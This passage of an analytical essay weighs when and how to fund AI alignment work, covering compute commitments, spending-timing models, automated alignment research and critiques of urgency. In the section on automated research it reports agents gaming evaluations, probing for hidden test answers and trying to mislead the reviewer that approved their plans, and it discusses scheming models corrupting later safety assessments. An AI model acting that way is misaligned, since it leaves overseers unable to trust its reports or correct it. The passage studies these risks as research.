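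The warning about delay therefore applies best to alignment work that customers can't see and won't pay for, such as research on AI systems' hidden aims. When that work falls behind, no rise in price draws researchers into it. Progress in capabilities still helps somewhat by giving researchers more revealing models to study. Acemoglu and colleagues find that their main results hold when the two sectors share some knowledge, but the sharing in AI may be stronger than they envisioned.

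### What computing contracts commit a company to

Long contracts may also make redirection harder over time. In an amended prospectus of 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, most of them for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

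Anthropic can't easily cancel its largest contracts. Sean reports that it must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110.0 billion with Amazon, or pay the difference. It also owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, although it can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Other deals are easier to cancel. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either side could give 90 days' notice to end the agreement Anthropic made with SpaceX in May, which is worth nearly $45 billion.

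These terms fix what Anthropic pays, but the company can still move chips from one kind of research to another. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that Anthropic built to assign work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The software took years of investment to build, so a developer without such a system might find reassignment harder. On the middle estimate, doubling Anthropic's safety share would take another $1.2 billion of computing a year, or 1.7% of the payments due in the 12 months from September. Anthropic wouldn't have to renegotiate any contracts to do this.

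The contracts put pressure on how executives use the chips. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while much of what Anthropic owes stays the same. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it isn't about to run out of money. But chips used to study concealed aims bring in no revenue, and a big shift away from products will be harder to defend as the fixed payments grow, though a modest shift should remain affordable.

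### What Operation Warp Speed could and couldn't hurry

Operation Warp Speed, Aschenbrenner's model for an alignment programme, is the best-known recent case of a government trying to speed up development by spending more. Developing a vaccine can take 10 years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a post by GAO, the American government's audit office. The Trump administration launched the programme in May 2020, and regulators authorised two covid vaccines that December. The government invested more than $30 billion in developing vaccines and in manufacturing and buying doses, according to a Reuters story carried by Rappler.

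Much of the time saved came from doing steps at the same time that companies normally do one after another. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report to Congress, describes how the programme backed vaccines that worked in different ways, so that it could still succeed if one failed. Companies overlapped some phases of their trials with each other and with animal studies. They also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, a risk few would take with only their own money. The government made suppliers put vaccine production first.

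An alignment programme could also overlap some of its stages. In the worked example, staff already in place could begin the research six months before recruiting ends, and developers could prepare for adoption during the last three months of research. That would cut the total from 45 months to 36, which saves more time than doubling the number of research teams would. Funders would have to accept some waste, because developers would sometimes prepare for results that never came.

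Extra money can speed up a vaccine trial by paying for more volunteers, so that the necessary number of infections occurs sooner. But American regulators also wanted half the participants to have been followed for at least two months after their last dose, and more money could not shorten that period.

The programme also built on decades of work on messenger RNA, the basis of the first two authorised vaccines. Scientists already knew from research on related coronaviruses which protein to target and how to hold it in a useful shape. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020 and began human trials in March, two months before Operation Warp Speed began. Pfizer paid for its own development and took a large advance order from the government. The seven months from launch to authorisation are therefore a poor estimate of how long a crash programme needs when the basic science is missing.

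Some of the research that a crash programme in AI alignment would need has already been done. Researchers know how to train models on human judgments, filter dangerous requests and use weaker models to monitor stronger ones, and such a programme could probably improve and spread those methods within a year or two. Progress on concealed aims would be harder to speed up. Vaccine researchers can count who fell ill in a trial, but alignment researchers have no comparably reliable test for whether a model behaves well only while someone is watching, and they would have to invent one before they could speed up trials of possible fixes.

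## Whether to spend now or wait for AI that can do the research

A funder who doubts that a crash programme would finish in time could instead keep the money until AI systems can do alignment research, then pay to use them. By then it should also be clearer which problems need solving. But some of the work may have needed to start earlier.

### Reasons to work early and reasons to work late

Ord set out the general question in a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. His main reason for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness, is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safe may find that another kind mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less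 than a tenth as much as the same effort later.

There are also reasons to spend now. A change of direction helps more the sooner it comes, because less effort is wasted. Training a person or improving an organisation brings benefits for more years if done early. Early work can also make a field grow, and Ord guessed that an hour spent building a young movement could well yield a hundred hours of work later. Some research also takes a long time because its steps must be done in order. Ord was least certain about this last reason, since examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years would usually be enough.

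Ord therefore advised spending the next decade mostly on setting direction, improving skills and building the field, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That decade ended in 2024, and his median for transformative AI is now 2038, so by his original reasoning it is time for research on specific risks. Nearsightedness is also a weaker objection to that research now that researchers can study models that deceive and cheat.

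Ord later added one reason, from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, to do some specific research early. Early work hedges against AI arriving before many people have worked on the problem, when each extra hour matters more.

### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned considerations like these into a mathematical model. A single funder controls all the money earmarked for AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research (x), how much to spend on influence over AI developers (y), and how much to leave invested. The stocks of money, M, and research, R, change as follows:

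dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^η × R^α + λR

Here r is the return on invested money, and η sets how quickly the returns to a year's research spending diminish. If α is positive, existing research makes further research cheaper. If λ is negative, research slowly goes out of date. Influence follows a similar equation, except that it also gets more expensive as more groups compete for it.

Research and influence together make up preparedness, S. If AI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that things go well is

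Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A little more work achieves the most when the world is partly prepared, and almost nothing when it is very unprepared or already well prepared. A harder problem has a higher S₀, and l sets how steep the middle of the curve is. The model weights Q by the probability of AI arriving at each date, then computes the spending schedule with the best overall chance of success.

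Much of the case for steady early spending comes from η. Cook guessed that it was 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more new research (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). Leaving out the effects of α and λ, if $1 million spent in one year produces one unit of research, a funder who spends $10 million evenly over ten years gets ten units. Spending it all in the final year produces only two. Even if the money were first invested at 20% a year and grew to $62 million, spending it in one year would produce only about 3.4 units.

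The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030, according to Cook and Corlouer.

| Median date for AGI | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near, but slower spending if it is decades away. A funder with little time has to raise preparedness at once or not at all, while one with plenty of time can let its money grow until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer thought that funders were spending at most 3% a year, which was too little in all of these cases.

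They also added a "fire alarm" to the model, a final period in which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. When this period lasted a year and the funder could spend 20% of the money in it, the model's measure of success rose by 56%. The best strategy was also to spend faster beforehand, which counts against saving money for last-minute opportunities.

Other models support slower spending. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes one in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI comes soon, though its author admits that the model isn't correct. In both models, the best rate is higher when AGI is near, but the size of the increase differs.

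The inputs are now out of date. Cook and Corlouer used an online forecast with a median date of 2040 as a guide. They estimated the main donors' wealth at about $32 billion. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after they published. Their model assumes smooth investment returns, so it leaves out the risk that money saved for later disappears.

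A bigger limitation today is that the model treats AI capabilities and safety research as independent. Users can represent AI assistants only roughly, for example by raising the returns to research during the fire alarm. Cook and Corlouer didn't expect this limitation to affect their results much. Since then, AI systems have begun to do alignment research.

### Experiments with automated alignment research

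Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the experiment in which Anthropic's agents far outdid two human researchers. The problem was how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score after training on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

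Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents worked 800 hours in total, probably several times as long as the two people, so the experiment is better evidence that cheap, plentiful labour is effective than that an agent achieves more per hour than a person.

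The agents' methods did not always work on new tasks. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and coding, and one worked on both while the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

A second experiment, in August 2026, came closer to what AI companies need. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that would correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, one kind at a time. These included deception, flattery and gaming a measure of success. The agents read the literature, proposed methods and shared their results for up to 48 hours, and each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.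 A method had to improve results on three to five safety tests together without making the model noticeably less capable. For all ten failures, models trained with the leading methods also did better than the original models on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, a full run by five agents costs at most $960 in model fees, which is less than one researcher costs for eight hours.

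The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, because people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. They also found that starting some runs from the researchers' ideas made no difference, so the agents did not seem to need human direction on problems of this kind.

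In the most ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early Opus scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet was trying to raise Opus's score on that same audit, and nobody tested whether the gains would last after further training on other tasks.

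These results make the strongest case for waiting. Someone who hires a researcher in 2027 to find better training methods may be paying for work that agents could do a few months later at a small fraction of the price. Agents would also remove much of the time spent recruiting and training staff, which slows new programmes.

The saving would apply to only some of the work, though. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), people were still pivotal when research agents had to create new benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. That fits the finding that agents need no guidance once a benchmark exists. Wen and colleagues likewise conclude that the main bottleneck is moving from doing research to designing evaluations that agents can work toward without gaming them.

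### When nobody can check the answer

Some of the most important questions in alignment may have no such evaluation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from AISI (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes tasks with clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, from what it calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe to release is a fuzzy task.

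Their argument does not depend on the agents being malicious. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make errors no human would make, such as giving a test for hidden scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes.

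Errors shared across studies can make the evidence look far stronger than it is. Suppose ten studies conclude that a new model is safe, and each would miss a scheming model 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss it about 6 times in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, and that assumption would make them all miss the scheming, the chance of missing it is at least 5%. Researchers in other sciences find such mistakes when a later experiment fails or a product breaks, but in alignment, the failure that reveals the mistake could be the catastrophe the research was meant to prevent.

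There are early signs of this problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of three case studies from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that independent reruns converged on the same strategies and failures. Rerunning the experiment would therefore have been a poor check on the first result.

An agent might also deceive its supervisors. Plans for automated alignment usually have each generation of AI help to test the next, so a scheming model near the start of the chain could corrupt every later assessment. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of it was crude, such as resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. In the April experiment, agents uncovered hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the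 score changed. None of the researchers had predicted how their agents would cheat. Chen and colleagues say their own agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so an agent that tried harder could avoid it more often.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI risk, thinks people can still check much of this research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he argues that a lot of it looks like normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. Conceptual work is harder to judge, he says, but automated experimenters could do a huge amount of testing to help automate that too. *Alignment is not solved* is also hopeful, because automation will come in small steps, so safeguards can improve along with it, and because models can repeat their most interesting findings many times to build confidence in them. Repetition is a good defence against chance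 results, but it does very little to correct an assumption that every copy of the model shares.

Even if alignment research can be automated safely, automated capability research may go faster. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that capability researchers can ultimately measure success by revenue and can recover from failures, while alignment researchers depend on fallible judgement and may not get a second try. Chen and colleagues also worry about speed. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so each attempt to fix it would take much longer.

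### Building the tools and tests first

AI companies will have to decide how much of the automated research to check. Ajeya Cotra of METR told 80,000 Hours that checking everything slows the work down, but not checking gives the AI systems the power to take over.

At the prices from the August experiment, checking can quickly become the main cost. If an agent needs ten hours at $4 an hour to produce a result, and an expert needs two hours at $150 an hour to check it, the result costs $340, $300 of it for checking. Making the agent ten times cheaper would lower the total by only 11%, while halving the checking time would lower it by 44%.

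This supports an intermediate strategy of spending now on whatever will make automated research trustworthy. Some of that work has begun. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents can find the internal features of a model that respond to a given concept, using experts' answers as the reference. HackBench, part of *Aligning Autoresearch*, tests whether agents can locate cheating in a piece of research. Current agents are not good enough at this for a company to hand the checking to another AI.

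Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to study fuzzy tasks when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers could give non-experts problems that only experts can judge, then measure which kinds of AI assistance bring the non-experts closest to the experts. They could give agents the early notes from a finished project that isn't in their training data and compare the agents' conclusions with the project's actual conclusions. Or one team could hide errors in a body of research while another tries to find them. This work needs people, but it doesn't have to wait for better models.

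### Saving money to buy AI labour

Donors could instead hold on to most of their money. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss spending philanthropic money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI improves very quickly by doing its own research. They also suggest that wealthy donors consider delegating much of their giving.

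MacAskill and Tom Davidson had made a fuller case in July, in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They think a donor who expects transformative AI could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times the original investment. In their view, donors could still spend the money after AGI arrives, because AI workers would then remove the hiring bottleneck that slows organisations' growth. A donor could direct those workers to neglected subjects, including how AI models work internally.

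The case for waiting depends far more on what AI labour can do than on stock market returns. In the earlier example with η at 0.3, a tenfold return turns $10 million into $100 million, which buys four units of research in a single year. A hundredfold return buys eight. Steady spending from the start produces ten, even with no return on the money waiting to be spent. With a tenfold return, waiting produces more than steady spending if AI labour makes money easier to turn into research, raising η above 0.5. If agents do the work 37 times more cheaply than people, as the hourly rates in the August experiment suggest, waiting with the same tenfold return buys about 12 units even with η at 0.3.

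*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* is a reply from Manifund, a funding platform that would gain from earlier giving. It reports that a draft by MacAskill had large donors giving away about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and it recommends 30 to 50% instead. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their fortunes would grow along with those of a donor who waits. A donor who gives $1 billion now might supply half of a year's funding. If that donor waited and everybody's money grew tenfold while $100 billion a year of new giving was on its way, the donor's $10 billion would be about 1% of the total.

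That comparison matters if a donor's influence depends on their share of all giving, but not if a project needs $10 billion, which richer newcomers might provide anyway. Manifund's other objections are harder to answer. Organisations need calendar time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors learn to give well by giving. Giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment also looks uncomfortably like the loss of human control that the money is supposed to prevent.

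MacAskill partly agrees. He would fund good opportunities now, perhaps spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thinks the best spending often prepares donors to give more and faster later. He also worries that the whole argument could fail if philanthropy grows only through experience that no amount of thinking can speed up.

Savers might also be unable to buy the AI labour they were waiting for. If companies keep their best models in-house, a foundation would be bidding for second-best ones. The companies would also want the same chips for capability research, and could probably pay more.

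### Whether early arrival gives effort more leverage

The right strategy also depends on which arrival date a funder plans for. In its January 2026 note, Forethought separates the probability of a date from the leverage it offers, meaning how much good the effort would do if AI research became fully automated by then. For work against an AI takeover, leverage is

(reduction in the chance of takeover) × (value of the future if there is no takeover)

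The case for planning around 2027 is mainly about reducing risk. Takeover is more likely if AI arrives early, and each extra person then makes a bigger difference, as in Cotton-Barratt's hedge. But if AI arrives later, people have time to gather resources and understand the problem better. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by about two to six from 2027 to 2035.

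They also suggest that early arrival might be less dangerous than it looks, because today's models learn first from human writing, which may make it easier to teach them human values. A later kind of AI might lack that advantage.

They think others have neglected how the timing of AI affects the value of the future. If AI arrives later, progress will probably be slower at the critical time, so institutions will be better able to stop a small group from seizing power. But China would be more likely to lead, which they expect to make extreme concentration of power more likely, and there would be more time for a war or an engineered pandemic to happen first. They estimate that a future without takeover is worth 30 to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027. Lowering the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by 1.3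 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

This comparison is why MacAskill and Taylor advise experienced researchers to plan for earlier dates than funders do. Other efforts to improve the future, such as preventing coups, probably have the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away.

These estimates deserve little weight. On a scale where 1 would be a near-certain excellent outcome, Taylor gives the 2027 scenario 0.21 and MacAskill gives it 0.044, about a fifth of that. They write that estimates made on a different day could easily have favoured 2027. The probability of each scenario can also outweigh a difference in leverage of this size. A funder who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should plan mainly for 2027 unless its leverage would be more than twice as great in 2035.

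### Conditions that favour each strategy

Paying human researchers now is the best choice for work that takes years, or that people will have to judge for themselves no matter how good AI agents become. It is also the best choice if automated researchers turn out to be untrustworthy, or if AI progress is slow enough for new recruits to become experts before they are needed. If full automation comes in 2027, the best use of money for people will be to free up experienced researchers who already have projects under way. Paying people to tune training methods against existing benchmarks makes the least sense, because agents can already do that cheaply.

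Tools and tests are worth more the sooner AI can do research, provided they are ready before companies start to rely on that research. They would still be useful if AI took over research late, because human researchers also need better ways to tell whether a model is aligned. This strategy would not work if nobody could find a valid test for the dangerous failures. It would also add little if AI companies were already building the same tools and letting outsiders use them.

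Saving money does more good than spending it now only if the investments do well, AI that can do the research well is available to buy, people can check its work, and enough time remains to use it before it is too late for the work to matter. If each condition has an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is about 24%. Saved money would then have to do more than four times as much good in that case as it would do now. It might do so if it pays for work that AI agents can do at a small fraction of the human price, so a large donor who has already funded the best current projects has reason to save some money. Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, who can usually find good uses for all their money today.

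## Whether urgency does harm of its own

A donor who waits also avoids the mistakes people make in a hurry. Critics of the case for urgency say that, besides wasting money, talk of a short window draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, benefits the people who spread it, and leads funders to support poor research. They also say it could discredit the whole field if the predicted year passes uneventfully.

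### Attention to present harms

In a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies how automated systems affect people's rights, Loi and colleagues accept that long-term safety research and work on present harms could inform each other. They argue that the two conflict when people multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, since the result outweighs any harm to people alive today, including violations of their rights. They call this false precision because the 1% is somebody's judgment about an unprecedented event, not an observed frequency.

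They also think these priorities suit AI companies, which can look responsible by funding research on superintelligence while avoiding accountability for what their products do now. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to alignment-focused research as evidence of where the money goes. In job advertisements from August 2025, they found that Anthropic and OpenAI had fewer research openings on AI's effects on society. These figures don't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

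The objection to counting future people doesn't affect every argument for urgency. Jones's calculation gave future generations no value and, after its units were corrected, still supported heavy spending if the risk was 5%. But that 5% is also a judgment, so the complaint about false precision applies fully to this calculation.

Others worry about what gets left off the political agenda. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers such as military AI systems that already help to kill people (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) thinks the press is missing a deadlier problem: America's public-interest regulators no longer function.

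The best test of the displacement claim so far is a set of three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed people's ratings.

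| What participants rated | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

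The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but didn't reliably make them less concerned about immediate harms. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from those harms was the 0.42-point drop in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses. The larger third study didn't reproduce it.

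A poll from October 2026 fits this result. After weeks of warnings from company leaders, about 8 in 10 Americans considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Some readers have concluded too much from the experiments. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats them as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of coverage.

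Even when people become more worried about two problems at once, money and staff assigned to one aren't available for the other. If a regulator with 20 inspectors assigns five to frontier models, it has 15 left to investigate discriminatory hiring software. A legislature also has limited time to debate AI. To find out whether warnings divert resources in this way, researchers would have to track budgets, staff and bills before and after a wave of warnings, and estimate what would have happened without it.

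Displacement also depends on where the money comes from. If Anthropic doubled its safety share by taking compute from capability research, bias researchers would lose nothing. Displacement is more likely when the money comes from a fixed safety budget or a foundation's AI grants. For example, Loi and colleagues say companies may neglect research on emotional manipulation by chatbots when work on existential risk takes up much of their alignment funding.

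Some measures can help with both present and future harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts put weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, concentrated power and false information among the most important risks, which include both present and future dangers. The study recommends liability, mandatory insurance and monitoring, which would apply to discriminatory products as well as dangerous ones. People who worry about extinction also have a practical reason to pay attention to present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs and mental health.

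### Who gains from the warnings

The companies have clear interests. When Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and independent testing in September 2026, both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and ABC News reports that they seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Stoller considers this a more immediate danger than the one the companies warn about (*Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, 2026). Atal Ahmadzai goes further, accusing corporations of orchestrating a panic to get rules that protect the powerful (*Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, 2026). Nonprofits also have an interest, since donors who believe time is short will give more to groups working on the problem.

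People who dismiss the warnings can also gain from doing so. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on science and technology, blames the alarm on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

An interest makes a warning less informative, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false. Suppose someone puts the chance of a serious danger at 20%. A company that profits from alarm would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning should raise the estimate only to 22%:

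(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22

If an independent scientist would warn 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, the same calculation gives a 43% chance that the danger is real after the scientist warns. The company's warning provides very little evidence, but it is no reason to lower the estimate below 20%.

There is also good evidence that the warnings are sincere. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that Amodei was discussing superintelligence risk in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions in equity when he left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss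 of power. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but these facts don't depend on his judgment.

Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders believe what they say but sees no reason for anyone else to believe it. He says that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement devoted to improving how people reason. If he is right, insiders who resign in alarm may have learned their views from the same few essays, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion separately.

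Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5% before the discussion. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Much of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

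Interviews with AI researchers in 2025 suggest that workplaces shape opinions as well. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found that company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Sceptical interviewees said companies exaggerate to please investors, but an academic who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are more useful for explaining the disagreement than for measuring it. If workplace pressures are a reason to discount the companies' views, they are also a reason to discount the academics' views somewhat and to rely more on measurements such as METR's.

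Conflicts of interest matter more in choosing a remedy than in judging whether the danger is real. Even when a danger is real, a company can propose rules that hurt its smaller rivals, such as requiring tests that only a rich company can afford. Voluntarily moving compute out of capability research is harder to explain as profiteering, because the company bears the cost. It could still be a cheap way to head off stricter regulation, which is a good reason to have outsiders check that the compute has moved.

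### Research bought in a hurry

A funder who expects the window to close in two years has little time to examine proposals, so the easy choices are well-known applicants and methods that can use money immediately. New recruits then learn those methods, build careers on them and design benchmarks around them. If the methods turn out to be wrong, many people will have reasons to defend them. Hasty work may also accidentally speed up AI capabilities.

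Good evidence about hurried alignment grants is scarce. Anthropic's short-term computing deals show that haste raises prices, but not that it lowers quality. Operation Warp Speed is better documented, and it is more encouraging because it moved fast without relying on a single kind of vaccine.

However, clinical trials would have exposed a bad vaccine, while poor research on AI systems' concealed aims could attract money for years before anyone noticed. This objection is much weaker for work with a clear measure of success, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

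Whether careful review is worth the wait can depend on how long the project takes. Suppose review takes six months longer than a quick decision and raises the project's chance of success from 30% to 40%. As in the earlier example, the window is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5 or 10 years. If the project needs 2 years after the decision, it has a 75% chance of finishing in time with or without the extra six months. Careful review then gives a 30% chance of useful results, against 22.5% for the quick decision. If the project needs 2 years and 9 months, the extra six months make it miss the three-year window. Careful review then gives a 20% chance, while the quick decision still gives 22.5%.

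Funders can avoid much of this dilemma by deciding quickly on small grants and slowly on large ones. If ten projects each need $1 million for a first stage and $10 million for a second, funding both stages of every project at the start costs $110 million. Funding all ten first stages, and then the second stage of only the two most promising projects, costs $30 million, and the researchers can start just as soon. This works only if the first stage reveals something about a project's quality and funders are willing to stop projects run by people they know.

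Slow funding can also commit the field to the wrong methods, because the techniques developers already use get harder to replace while funders deliberate.

### When a warning doesn't come true

Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If it doesn't arrive, he won't have been wrong, since a 20% forecast implies that the event will fail to happen four times out of five. The quiet years will still say a little about his judgment. Suppose someone is undecided between Ord and a sceptic who gave a 2% chance. After five years without transformative AI, the probability that Ord had the better estimate falls from 50% to 45%:

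0.8 / (0.8 + 0.98) ≈ 0.45

If transformative AI had arrived, it would have risen to 91%.

A long record can count heavily against a forecaster. If someone gives each of ten unrelated events a 20% chance and none of them happens, bad luck is still a reasonable explanation, because this would occur 11% of the time even if every estimate were right. For twenty events, the figure is about 1%. Repeating the same five-year warning every January doesn't produce such a record, because the periods overlap.

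Transformative AI can only arrive once, so forecasters have to be judged on smaller predictions, such as benchmark scores and incidents. They deserve less trust if the events they call 20% likely happen far less than a fifth of the time, or if they do worse than someone who extends the current trend. They should also lose trust if they push back their predicted date for transformative AI by a year every year. The forecasters who have moved their dates in both directions have at least avoided that. Forecasters who never define the event they are predicting should get no credit, because no outcome could count against them.

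The public may not reason this way, and research on weather warnings gives some idea of how people react. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. People followed the advice less when 38 of the computer's 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when it gave nine fewer false alarms, though the effect was moderate, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. When the forecast included the probability of frost, people were more likely to follow the advice and made better decisions.

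Giving forecasts as probabilities doesn't completely solve the problem of false alarms. *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025) reports an experiment in which false alarms changed farmers' beliefs about a forecast's accuracy even when the forecast was probabilistic. AI forecasts also take longer to check than weather forecasts, which people can check the next morning.

Many false alarms are unavoidable when the possible loss is large. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* describes a warning system as a rule that turns the chance of an event and the possible losses into a decision. In a simple version, a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. If salting a road costs a town $1,000 and prevents $10,000 of damage when there is frost, the town should salt whenever the chance of frost is above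 10%. Over five nights that each have a 20% chance of frost, salting every night costs $5,000. On average, it prevents $10,000 of damage and is unnecessary on four of the five nights.

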